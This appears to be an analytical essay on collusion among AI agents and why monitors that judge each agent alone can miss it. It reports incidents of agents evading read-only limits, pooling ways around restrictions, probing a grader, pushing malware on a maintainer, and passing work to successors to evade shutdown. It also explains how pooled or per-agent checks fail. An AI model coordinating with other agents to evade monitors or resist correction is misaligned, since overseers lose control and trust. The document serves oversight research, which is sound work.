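Other agents tried to work out how a grader judged them. In mid-June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki during a task that involved online research. Clark reports that they were meant to have read-only access to the internet. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

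*The Mechanics of a Swarm* reconstructs what these agents knew about their grading. In 377 edits about it, made under 205 names, no agent reported learning whether an answer was right. The agents guessed that they would reach the next round only if their last answer was correct, but they compared experiences and found that a wrong answer did not always end the task. They communicated explicitly and shared an interest in the grader, but this is evidence of shared information more than of different roles.

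Anderson cites another case from the past year, in which Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware.

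## What does a check miss when it judges each agent alone?

OpenAI did not run its monitors during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. A typical monitor would have read each agent's record separately, and Anderson knows of no current protocol that works differently. The safety tests that companies publish with new models also tend to examine one agent at a time. Anderson lists only two exceptions: some basic evaluations of Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

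These checks rest on the acting-alone assumption, which is that each monitored agent decides what to do independently of the others. If the assumption holds, the agents' actions combine into something harmful only by coincidence, so an overseer loses little by reading each agent's records separately. Economists and auditors have relied on similar assumptions for much longer and have studied how they fail.

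### Rules that only a group gains by breaking

In the company that pays its invoices using two agents, one requests payments and the other approves them. The requester can either submit only genuine invoices or add false ones. The approver can either verify each request or approve it without looking. If only one agent breaks its rule, it gains nothing and risks a penalty. If both do, the false payments go through and both profit. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the requester's first.

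| | Approver verifies | Approver doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Requester is honest | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Requester adds false invoices | −1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Honest requests and careful approval form a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that changed its behaviour alone would see its payoff fall from 1 to −1. If both agents change together, however, each agent's payoff rises from 1 to 3, and neither would gain by changing back. A designer who checks only what each agent could gain by itself would miss this and conclude that the rules work.

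*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) covers this problem for players who can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. Such players keep an agreement only if they want to, so any agreement has to be self-enforcing. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but a coalition may still find a joint change that benefits all its members. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no coalition can gain by a change that is itself self-enforcing. In the table, the dishonest outcome is coalition-proof but the honest one is not.

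Suppose the company now rewards reporting, so that an agent that keeps its own rule and reports its partner's breach earns 4 in total. The two agents would still do better by cheating together than by both being honest, but each would now prefer to report the other, since 4 is more than 3. The plan to cheat is no longer self-enforcing, so honesty becomes coalition-proof. Honesty still fails an older and stricter test, the economist Robert Aumann's strong Nash equilibrium, which requires that no coalition could benefit from a joint change, even one its own members would then abandon. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider that test too strong for this reason.

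If the two agents don't communicate, they would both have to stop being honest at the same moment. If the requester believes that the approver will skip verification with probability p, it expects to earn 3p − (1 − p) on average by adding false invoices. This exceeds the 1 it gets for honesty only if p is above ½. If both agents have always been honest, neither has much reason to think the other is that likely to cheat. Copies of the same model might have more reason to, because they tend to think alike.

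The supervisor can also collude. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation whose owner relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the worker wants kept from the owner, and can hide it but not forge it. If hiding the evidence is worth 4 to the worker, the worker can offer the supervisor up to 4 to keep quiet. The owner must then pay the supervisor at least that much for reporting, or reduce what the worker gains from silence. Tirole concludes that coalitions can considerably reduce supervisory effort and communication within a hierarchy.

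In Tirole's model, the worker has to bribe the supervisor to stay quiet. The reviewers in Avalon-M1 would not have needed a bribe, because they shared a reward with the agents they reviewed.

### Separated duties and colluding people

The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* list segregation of duties among the controls that federal agencies should design. Suppose one employee in 100 would steal if given the chance. If separating duties means that a theft needs two employees, and their honesty is unrelated, only one pair in 10,000 would commit it.

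That figure holds only if the two people are paired at random. If a dishonest requester can choose among 20 approvers, the chance that at least one of them is also dishonest is about 18%. The requester still has to find that person without alerting the other 19, which is hard, but the protection is far weaker than a one-in-10,000 chance would imply.

Auditors do not promise to catch such pairs. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), acknowledged in an archived standard that "a properly planned and performed audit may not detect a material misstatement", and gave collusion as one reason. Its current standard, *AS 2401*, requires auditors to obtain "reasonable assurance", not a guarantee, that accounts are free of material misstatement. Collusion can also make false evidence persuasive, because two matching records are strong evidence only if the people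 who wrote them acted separately. For example, an auditor may ask a supplier to confirm an invoice that the supplier helped to invent.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly collects cases that its members have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | A quarter of cases cost at least |
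|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

ACFE suggests that losses rise with the number of perpetrators partly because people working together can more easily bypass controls. The figures are consistent with this but do not establish it, since two thieves who never helped each other would also steal about twice as much as one. The median loss for two perpetrators is $62,500 each, only slightly more than the $55,000 for someone acting alone. For larger groups, the median would be $108,000 each if every group had three people. That looks more like an advantage of working together, but many groups may have been larger, which would reduce the amount per person.

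Some types of fraud are also larger and more likely to involve several people. A bribe needs someone to pay it and someone to take it, and the median corruption case cost $150,000, compared with $100,000 for theft or misuse of the employer's assets. More than half of the cases of financial statement fraud, the most expensive type by far, involved several perpetrators. The data also cannot include frauds that nobody discovered, so if collusion is very good at hiding fraud, the most successful examples are missing.

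The ACFE attributes more than half of all fraud cases to missing controls or to someone overriding them, which one person can often do. Separated duties therefore also fail without collusion, and collusion should not be the first concern of a company with no working controls.

Median losses were higher when the perpetrator had help from a customer ($372,000) or a vendor ($240,000) than from another employee ($200,000), possibly because an employer can't inspect an outsider's records as easily as its own. A company whose AI agents deal with other companies' agents has the same difficulty.

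Organisations can also catch fraud through tips, which do not depend on separating duties. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. AI agents may not provide such tips, since investigators found none that tried to alert a human during the Hugging Face attack.

### Sixteen suspicion scores

A per-agent check can miss misconduct even if every agent's record contains some evidence of it. Suppose a monitor gives each of 16 agents a suspicion score. Honest agents' scores are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The overseer accepts a 2% chance of a false alarm across the whole group.

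The overseer can test each agent separately or pool the scores. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 2% with separate tests, it can flag only agents that score above 3.02. With pooling, it divides the sum of the 16 independent scores by the sum's standard deviation, √16 = 4, and raises the alarm if the result is above 2.05.

Now suppose misconduct raises each agent's score by 0.5. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a score from the original bell curve is below x. The separate tests flag at least one agent with probability

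1 − Φ(3.02 − 0.5)¹⁶ ≈ 9%.

The total has risen by 8, which is 2 after dividing by 4, so the pooled test raises the alarm with probability

1 − Φ(2.05 − 2) ≈ 48%.

If one agent has the whole excess of 8, its own score will almost certainly exceed 3.02. The sum is unchanged, so the pooled test still detects the excess only 48% of the time.

The task becomes harder if the 16 agents are among 1,600 and the overseer does not know which ones they are. With so many separate tests, the threshold for each has to rise to 4.21. The pooled test has to detect the same excess of 8 in the sum of all 1,600 scores, which has a standard deviation of 40.

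| Where the excess appears | Agents tested | Separate tests raise the alarm | Pooled test raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in each of 16 records | 16 | 9% | 48% |
| 8 in one record | 16 | almost always | 48% |
| 0.5 in each of 16 records | 1,600 | 2% | 3% |
| 8 in one record | 1,600 | almost always | 3% |

Separate tests are good at finding one agent that does something conspicuous, while pooled tests are better at finding many agents that each do a little. An overseer of the 16 agents can run both, each with a 1% false-alarm rate. This still catches the single agent almost every time and catches the spread-out misconduct at least 37% of the time.

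Among 1,600 agents, pooling is useful only if the overseer knows whom to group. If the overseer divided them into 100 groups of 16 and one group happened to contain exactly the right agents, the chance of an alarm would still be only about 8%, because testing 100 groups requires a stricter threshold for each. If the overseer had independent information pointing to that group, such as that its agents all worked on the same files, it could test that group alone, and the chance would return to 48%.

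More evidence also improves detection. If the monitor scores the original 16 agents on four separate days and the overseer combines the results, the pooled test detects the spread-out misconduct 97% of the time, compared with 30% for the separate tests.

These figures for the pooled test assume that honest agents' scores vary independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. A difficult task or an oddly worded instruction might make all of them look slightly suspicious at once. If honest scores have a correlation of just 0.1, an overseer who ignores it gets false alarms about 10% of the time instead of 2%. Raising the threshold to correct this lowers the chance of detecting the spread-out misconduct on a single day from 48% to about 22%.

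Adding up scores is the simplest kind of pooled check, and it fails when no individual record looks suspicious. In the payment example, a monitor might give both the request and the approval a score of zero, so the total would also be zero. The overseer would need to read the two records together and check whether either agent had verified that the invoice was genuine.

In the inspector game, by contrast, the group escapes only because the inspector examines a single agent. Examining every agent separately would always catch the breach, so the solution there is to inspect more agents rather than use pooling.

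### Reasons to judge agents one at a time

Judging agents separately takes much less work. A company with 1,600 agents has 1,600 records to check, but about 1.3 million pairs of records and more than 10³⁷ possible groups of 16. It can't check every group, so it has to decide in advance which agents might be working together. If it decides wrongly, it can leave a group unexamined.

Checking agents together can also reduce privacy. A provider that runs agents for many customers can keep their data apart if it checks each agent alone, but a pooled check may have to combine different customers' records. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. Only in the first can an organisation examine all the agents on its own authority. In the others,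 a pooled check requires someone to share or collect records, and storing sensitive logs in one place creates a security risk.

A check that pools evidence across agents can also show that 16 agents look suspicious together without showing which of them to stop. Stopping all 16 would halt the work of any honest agents among them. Agents also often divide roles for ordinary reasons, so a pooled check that treats complementary behaviour as suspicious would raise many false alarms.

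These are good reasons to keep per-agent checks, which remain the best way to catch a single conspicuous breach. But these reasons do not show that agents act independently, which needs a separate argument.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known argument of this kind in 2022, adapting part of an earlier technical report, and repeated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He was responding to researchers who rejected the idea of having several highly capable AI systems check each other because they expected the systems to collude.

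Drexler argues that collusion depends on circumstances, many of which developers control. Collusion is easier among a few similar agents that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, see each other's actions and all know that this is their situation. It is also easier if the plan still works when some agents refuse. Developers can arrange the opposite conditions, often for practical reasons unrelated to collusion. For instance, using different models to propose answers improves quality, and using different critics helps find mistakes.

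Whether a plan can still work if some agents refuse matters more than the number of agents. Suppose each agent is willing to collude with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A plan that needs all five members of a panel succeeds once in 100,000 times, and adding members who must also agree makes success even rarer. If a plan needs any two willing agents, a group of five contains enough of them about 8% of the time, and a group of 20 about 61%.

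The Hugging Face attack met few of Drexler's conditions.

| What makes collusion harder | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many agents have to take part | There were many, but the attack did not need all of them |
| One defector can ruin the plan | A few agents refused and the attack continued |
| Agents differ in history and goals | About 95% ran on one model, and all were taking the same test |
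| Agents can communicate only through limited channels | OpenAI intended this, but the agents found a channel |
| Each agent decides once and sees little of the others | Some ran for days and read each other's posts |
| Agents lack shared knowledge of their situation | They had read the same paper about the test |

Drexler claims only that developers can build groups in which collusion is very unlikely, so the attack, which involved a badly arranged group, does not refute him. But because his claim is limited in this way, it cannot justify assuming that the agents in an existing system act alone. Someone first has to check that the system meets his conditions.

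Critics have replied that highly capable systems would find a way around the arrangement. If 20 systems would all do better by cooperating than by exposing each other, the overseer is relying on none of them thinking of something the designer missed. The systems might even predict each other's reasoning well enough to cooperate without messages. Drexler answers that these arguments don't show that collusion is inevitable, which critics would need to show before dismissing the whole approach.

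Drexler is right that a general worry about clever systems does not rule out every possible design. But the worry is more serious for a particular design, because the people who rely on it have to show that it works. It is also more serious for small groups of systems. Some readers who accept Drexler's argument for large, varied groups still expect two very capable systems set against each other to collude.

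### Failures that copies share

Correlated mistakes among copies are a more immediate problem, because they require no clever plan. Suppose a company has five AI reviewers, each of which misses 10% of violations. If they miss violations independently, only 1 in 100,000 violations gets past all five. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, about 5% of violations get past all of them. Each reviewer still misses 10%, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

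Drexler accepts that copies given identical inputs will give identical answers, including deceptive ones. For some purposes, a designer therefore has to treat several copies as a single source of information, and a second copy that agrees with the first adds little.

Anderson describes how the problem could affect agents that usually behave well. An agent with no lasting harmful goal may still misbehave in one situation, and several copies facing that situation may all misbehave at once. The behaviour might spread from agent to agent, as cheating did in the experiments with shared records. Or something in a shared environment, such as a code repository that all of a company's agents use, might trigger it in each agent separately. In the second case, an investigator would find no messages or agreement between the agents.

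It is unclear how often this would happen. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to mitigate, but Anderson suspects that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. The Hugging Face attack is also a biased sample, because the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat and so may have been unusually easy to persuade.

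If the agents that should object all stay silent for the same reason, that shared failure can help a group that has already divided roles evade the safeguard, though it does not create the division by itself.

### Safe members, unsafe group

Even agents that don't fail together can form an unsafe group. Engineers call a property compositional if a system has it whenever all its parts do. Weight limits work similarly, since ten boxes that each weigh less than 10 kilograms weigh less than 100 together. Anderson observes that safety often isn't compositional.

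One example is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group. Here is a simple example, not theirs, of how this might happen. Suppose every agent stops when told to, but first hands its unfinished work to a colleague, as a conscientious employee might. An overseer who tests any one agent will see it stop. But if the overseer stops the agents one after another because the work is harmful, the work continues until the last agent stops.

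The problem comes from how these agents' behaviours combine, so better tests of individual agents would not find it. None of the agents is defective, and handing over work is normally useful.

Anderson reports that Shen and colleagues found organisations of AI agents often acted less ethically than the same model did alone. Anderson gives two overlapping explanations: each agent may behave worse around other agents, or the group may do something that can be understood only as the action of the whole group. A per-agent check might notice the first if it examines agents while they are working together. It would probably miss the second, because each agent's record may show nothing wrong.

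These examples show that a group can be unsafe even when each member is safe, but not that this is usual. Some properties do carry over from members to the group. For example, if no agent has access to a database, and none can get access from someone else, the group has no access either. Limits on what agents can access are easier to extend to a group than judgements about how they behave, provided that the agents cannot combine their permissions.

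### Where the assumption is still reasonable

Drexler's conditions are easiest to meet in the systems he proposed them for, which answer questions and do not act over long periods. For example, a company might ask five models from different developers to review a proposed software change. Each sees only the change, answers once, keeps no memory of earlier reviews and has no way to contact the others. The change goes ahead only if all five approve it. To collude, all five would have to approve the same bad change without knowing what the others will do.

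The reviewers might still share a blind spot, since developers train their models on much of the same text. The company can measure this risk by planting known faults and counting how often all five reviewers miss the same one.

Some of these protections also work on copies. Copies that cannot communicate cannot agree on anything that depends on new information. Without a clock, they have difficulty coordinating when they act. Developers can also return a copy to an earlier saved state and rerun it under different conditions to see whether its answer depends on something it shouldn't. Drexler suggests this could make some kinds of deception unwise.

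Agents that work together for days on shared files see each other's traces, can try again after a failure, and often run on the same model because that is what the company has bought. Removing those features would make collusion harder, but would also remove much of the reason for using a group. For example, a company could not expect its coding agents to build one program if they couldn't see each other's changes.

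## How can an overseer tell whether agents are acting alone?

An overseer who cannot keep agents apart can still look for signs of coordination in their behavior. Economists have developed tests for such signs because cartels try not to leave evidence of an agreement.

### Two tests for a cartel

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, studied auctions in which firms submit sealed bids for a construction contract and the lowest bidder wins. In their model, each firm privately knows its own costs, and everyone can see certain other facts, such as each firm's distance from the site. If the firms compete, their bids have two properties that an analyst can test:

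- **Conditional independence:** once the analyst has accounted for the public facts, one firm's bid gives no information about another's.
- **Exchangeability:** firms in the same position bid alike. If two firms swapped distances and workloads, they would also swap bids, and a firm's bid depends on its rivals' costs but not on who those rivals are.

A cartel may break both conditions. Members that are not supposed to win often submit high bids to give the appearance of competition, which links their bids to the intended winner's. Cartel members may also compete less aggressively with each other than with outsiders.

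Suppose an analyst uses the public facts to predict what firms A and B will bid for four contracts. The table shows how far the actual bids were above or below the predictions, in thousands of dollars.

| Contract | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | +6 |
| 2 | +5 | −5 |
| 3 | −6 | +4 |
| 4 | +5 | −5 |

Whenever one firm bids lower than expected, the other bids higher than expected, as if they were taking turns to win. The correlation between these deviations is −98/102, or about −0.96.

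To decide whether a correlation r over n contracts could be due to chance, Bajari and Ye calculate

z = √(n − 3) × ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

and treat values beyond ±1.96 as significant. Here z is −1.956, so even this extreme correlation just misses the threshold because there are only four contracts.

To test exchangeability, the analyst could compare firm A's bids in similar auctions. If A bids $95,000 when its nearest rival is an outsider 80 miles from the site, but $105,000 when its nearest rival is B at the same distance, A is treating B differently for no visible reason.

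### Suspicious firms that were probably competing

Bajari and Ye applied the tests to road maintenance contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998. Four of the 23 pairs of firms that had met in at least four auctions failed the independence test, when chance alone would produce about one failure. Only one of those four pairs, firms 2 and 4, had met often, and their bids had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 auctions. Firms 2 and 5 failed the exchangeability test, and both firms' owners had been penalized for bid rigging in the 1980s.

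Bajari and Ye then asked two experienced contractors what profit margins were realistic. Collusion between either pair would have implied much higher margins than the contractors thought plausible, so the researchers concluded that competition was by far the most likely explanation. They do not treat this as proof, but the case shows why a failed test should lead to further investigation rather than straight to a penalty.

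Honest firms can fail the test if the analyst overlooks a public fact. For example, if two firms base their bids on the same subcontractor's quote, their bids will rise and fall together. In an early version of the analysis, many pairs of firms failed until it accounted for something contractors pointed out, which was that firms bid differently in states whose regulations they know well.

A cartel can also satisfy both conditions if every firm works out its competitive bid and then adds 10%. Bajari and Ye knew of no real cartel that had disguised itself this well. They also prove that if the public circumstances never change, an analyst cannot distinguish competition from a cartel that includes only some of the firms. An overseer therefore needs to observe agents in varied situations.

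### Applying the tests to agents

The two tests detect different kinds of role division. Suppose an overseer has complete records of the inspector game with four agents over many rounds. If a hidden draw decides who takes the exposed role, each agent takes it a quarter of the time, and no two ever take it together. The correlation between any two agents' choices is then −1/3, whereas it would be zero if they chose independently. For n agents the correlation is −1/(n − 1), so with 16 agents it is only −0.07, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

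If agent 3 takes the role in every round, no agent's behaviour varies, so the independence test has no correlation to detect. But agent 3 consistently behaves differently from three other agents in the same position, which violates exchangeability. The independence test therefore works better when roles shift, and the exchangeability test works better when they are stable. An honest division of labour can produce either pattern.

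### Why copies need a different baseline

Copies of one model can fail the independence test without coordinating, for the same reason that two firms using the same subcontractor can. Suppose two copies check the same invoices, half of which have a confusing layout. Each copy skips a verification step 40% of the time on the confusing invoices and never on the others.

Each copy skips the step on 20% of all invoices, and both skip it on 8%, whereas an overseer who assumes independence would expect 4%. The correlation is 0.25, which is just enough to fail the test over 67 invoices. An overseer who knew which invoices were confusing would find no correlation among them, but overseers will rarely know every feature of a task that affects a model.

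The remedy is to compare the group with copies that run in isolation:

1. Record each agent's instructions, tools and starting files.
2. Give the same inputs to fresh copies that cannot contact the others or see their traces, and repeat this many times.
3. Combine the isolated runs and measure how often the copies make the same choice, or how often their choices together produce the harmful outcome.
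4. Compare the results with those of the real group.

If two isolated copies both skip the step on 8% of invoices, the same rate in the group is no evidence of coordination. If the group's rate is 20%, something about working together has made the problem worse. Abrahamsson and colleagues used private stores to make a similar comparison in their note-sharing experiment, and showed that the agents' success depended on the shared store.

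The comparison is harder when agents work together for days, because each agent's inputs then include the others' work. An overseer could give the isolated copy the files from a different team that worked on the same task. If an agent has adapted to its partner's habits, its work should fit less well with the other team's.

Isolated copies can still coordinate. If they all see the same list of names and each assumes that the first agent takes the exposed role, they will divide the roles just as the group does. The isolated baseline would then make the group's role division look normal. To detect such a shared rule, the overseer could shuffle the names and check whether the roles change with the order. If the agents learned their roles in joint training, the model from before that training is a better baseline.

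### Measuring synergy

Correlations between pairs can miss patterns that involve a whole group. Riedl looked for such patterns in the number-guessing game by measuring synergy, the information that several agents' actions provide together but not separately. For example, if a light comes on exactly when two coins land on different sides, seeing one coin doesn't help you predict the light, but seeing both lets you predict it with certainty.

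Riedl's calculations use mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let V be a quantity that describes the whole group, and Xₖ the behaviour of agent k. The main formula is

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)].

S compares how well the group's present state, V, predicts its next state with the sum of how well each agent's present state, Xₖ, predicts it. A positive S indicates synergy. In Riedl's game, V was the group's error, and Xₖ was the difference between an agent's guess and an equal share of the target.

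Suppose two agents each guess high or low, and V records whether their guesses differ. In half of the games they differ in every round, and in the other half they match in every round, but each agent's guesses, taken alone, are random. We can then predict the next V with certainty from the current one, which gives 1 bit of information, while either agent's guess alone gives none. S is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

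Now suppose both agents always make the same guess and never change it, and V is that guess. Either agent alone predicts the next value perfectly, so S is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Duplication thus lowers the score and can hide synergy in a group that has both. This matters for copies of one model, which often behave alike. Riedl therefore also calculated synergy separately for every pair of agents.

### The two shuffles

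A high score could come from lasting roles or from good timing. To separate them, Riedl rearranged the records and recalculated the score.

One shuffle randomly reassigns the guesses among the agents within each round, which removes any consistent link between an agent and its guesses. If agent 1 always guesses 8 and agent 2 always guesses 7, the total is still 15 in every round, but after the shuffle each agent guesses 8 about half the time. A score that depends on which agent makes which guess should therefore fall.

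The other shuffle breaks the agents' alignment in time. Suppose agent 1 guesses 8, 7, 8, 7 while agent 2 guesses 7, 8, 7, 8, so their total is 15 every round. Shifting agent 2's record by one round keeps its habit of alternating, but the totals now swing between 16 and 14. A score that depends on the agents responding to each other at the right moment should fall. Riedl's main text describes this shuffle as disrupting the alignment between agents while preserving each agent's own pattern, as in this example, but the appendix describes it as cutting the whole group's history into short blocks and reordering them. Block shuffling leaves agents aligned within each block, so the two versions could give different results.

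### Too few rounds

Measures of information need a lot of data. Even if an analyst records each guess only as high or low, two agents' present and next guesses have 16 possible combinations. A game of 15 rounds provides only 14 observations, so some combinations never occur. Estimates from so little data tend to show information where there is none. Riedl uses several statistical corrections, but they cannot replace missing observations.

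On the main formula, only about 3.5% of the 600 groups had a significant result at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. When Riedl combined the groups, the result was highly significant. The formula may therefore be informative about a large population of groups, but an overseer could not use it to identify a single coordinating group.

The pairwise measure was significant in about 32% of groups, but the result depended on how Riedl prepared the data. When guesses were sorted into two categories, the measure was significant least often in groups whose agents were prompted to think about the other agents. With three categories and a correction based on simulated agents that did not coordinate, only those groups showed evidence of synergy. An overseer who chose the settings after seeing the data could easily get the result they expected.

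Even with better data, an overseer would still have to tell harmful role division from useful teamwork. Riedl found that groups succeeded more often when they had both high synergy and high redundancy, meaning that their members complemented each other and also shared some information. An effective team would fit that description whether it was solving a puzzle or deceiving an auditor.

### Measuring the effect on outcomes

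*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking whether some agents gain at the expense of the group's task. In its main setting, six agents divide the work on a software project by each choosing one job. The group earns more if agents choose important jobs that suit them and avoid choosing the same one. Two of the agents form a coalition, which in most versions has a private channel.

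Their measure starts with regret, the extra reward an agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same:

δᵢ = (agent i's best possible reward, given the others' choices) − (agent i's actual reward).

The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition. If the two coalition members have regrets of 1 and 3, their average is 2. If the other four agents have regrets of 4, 5, 5 and 6, their average is 5, so the coalition advantage is 3. The researchers also measure how far the group's total reward falls below the best possible.

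They compared this with a language model's scores for collusion in the messages. The two often disagreed. With GPT-4.1 mini, the messages looked innocent, but the coalition advantage was 18.5% higher than the baseline. Nakamura and colleagues call this hidden collusion. Agents based on the Kimi K2 models discussed collusion but often didn't act on it, even when better choices were available.

The evidence for collusion on paper is stronger than the evidence for hidden collusion. In a larger test with 19 models, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. The score for suspicious messages rose by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The average coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have changed what the agents did.

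The researchers then increased the GPT-4.1 mini runs from 10 to 50 and found a clearer rise of 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. But they had picked this model because its result stood out, and they rightly call the finding exploratory.

Two agents can also have a coalition advantage without meaning any harm. An extra channel can let them share more information and avoid choosing the same job, which would lower their regret. Checking the group's total reward can help an overseer distinguish this from collusion, since innocent coordination shouldn't reduce that total.

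Outside such experiments, the measure is difficult to use because the overseer has to know each agent's reward, what it could have done instead, and which agents might form a coalition. Nakamura and colleagues knew the coalition because they had created it. Another of their experiments suggests that an overseer might look first at agents that control shared resources. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared supplies reliably achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

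### Reading the models' internal activity

If neither messages nor actions reveal collusion, an overseer may be able to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in these numbers. Rose and colleagues trained probes on agents in committee discussions, where some agents had instructions to collude, and combined the probes' scores across each group.

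The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluding case higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When they moved the probes to a different task, in which agents hid messages in ordinary text, the best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Monitors that read only the text, with no hint of what to look for, could not tell colluding cases from honest ones.

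The probes transferred only partly to settings where collusion arose without instructions. This is a serious limitation because those settings are closer to emergent role division.

A probe that seems to detect collusion may be responding to the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests this possibility with agents that receive the instruction but refuse it, and with agents that receive identical prompts and choose for themselves whether to join. It also describes models that learned a collusive goal in training, so that no prompt mentioned it. The probes still identified these agents, even from messages they wrote before doing anything suspicious in public, so probes can detect more than the wording of a prompt.

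But these agents had a collusive goal. The two agents that pay a false invoice because their habits happen to fit together may not have one, and a probe would then have nothing to detect. The overseer also needs access to the activations, which a company normally lacks when it rents a model. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last.

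Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose one group in 1,000 colludes, and a detector catches 95% of colluding groups and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among 1,000 groups, it will flag about ten honest groups and probably the colluding one, so only about 9% of its alarms will be correct.

### Reassigning agents at random

An overseer can also make coordination harder without first detecting it. Randomly reassigning agents disrupts lasting partnerships and the precedents that agents build by working together. Suppose one of a company's 20 approvers approves invoices without checking them, and a requester has learned to send it the false ones. If the company picks an approver at random for every invoice, only 5% of the false invoices get through.

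If all 20 approvers are copies with the same careless habit, reassignment changes nothing. It may also fail if agents leave notes for their successors. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent left notes for PHASEONE[big], the agent that replaced it.

Reassignment also makes detection easier because it creates the varied situations that Bajari and Ye's tests require. If a requester submits many more false invoices when it works with one approver than with others, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

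When companies rotate agents, teams lose experience. A coding agent that has spent two days learning how a program works is more useful than a newcomer, and a team that keeps changing has less chance to specialise. Companies could limit this loss by rotating only the agents that approve or review work.

### Limiting or inspecting shared traces

Agents that cannot see each other's traces have less information to coordinate with, but most teams cannot work without shared files. Limiting each agent to the files its task needs is a compromise, though agents in complementary roles often need the same files.

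An overseer can also leave a private channel open but remove its secrecy. Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents to collude and had another copy of the model monitor their private channel. The monitor told the whole group about any coalition it found. Over 40 paired runs, this reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. A monitor can therefore work even if it runs on the same model as the agents, at least when they discuss their plans explicitly.

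This monitor had instructions to flag any private agreement about who would take which job, whether or not it affected anyone else. It would therefore also flag two honest colleagues who agreed not to duplicate each other's work.

In a related experiment, some agents spread false claims about when a colleague was available. Giving every agent a reliable record of the colleague's schedule reduced the number of agents that believed these claims from 8 in 40 to none. This remedy places almost no burden on honest agents, but it works only for claims that someone can verify.

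### Using other model families as monitors

A monitor from a different model family than the agents is less likely to share their blind spots or justify a violation in the same way. Wijk and colleagues faced this risk of shared errors when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, because their reading agents ran on one of the models involved. The benefit depends on how much the families' mistakes differ, which an overseer can estimate by planting known violations.

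A second family may also be weaker or more expensive, and using it may mean sending confidential records to another company. It could misread harmless shorthand if honest teams of copies write as tersely as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. If a company responds by requiring agents to explain every message fully, that slows the whole team.

### Rewarding agents that report others

Rewards for reporting weaken the trust that a group needs. In competition law, leniency programmes do this by reducing or cancelling the penalty for a cartel member that confesses. The US Department of Justice can grant immunity from criminal prosecution to the first member that comes forward, so each firm has a reason to confess before the others.

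Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimated that the US leniency programme raised the rate of cartel detection by 62% and lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59%. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so these figures depend on a model of how cartels behave. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) found that leniency in laboratory markets deterred cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. When they also paid people to report, prices fell to the competitive level.

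This is encouraging for rewards, but AI agents differ from firms in important ways. A firm that has agreed to fix prices knows it has something to confess, while agents that have drifted into complementary roles may not recognise that anything is wrong. If the agents are copies of one model, whatever leads one to stay silent may also lead the others to. A penalty deters an agent only if it affects how the agent chooses its actions, as a lower reward in training can.

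A reward can also encourage false reports. An agent that earns 1 point for every report and loses nothing when it is wrong does best by reporting everyone. If it loses 3 points for a false report, it gains on average only when it is more than 75% sure. But this penalty also discourages an honest agent from reporting something it is 60% sure is wrong, even though the overseer might want to hear about it. The company could instead reward only the reports it confirms and accept uncertain ones without reward or penalty.

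An overseer that rewards agents for reporting breaches would still have to watch for agents that encourage a breach in order to report it. Honest agents might also become less willing to share unfinished work if another agent could earn a reward by reporting any mistake in it. Finally, somebody has to read the reports, which nobody did while Google DeepMind's experiment was running.
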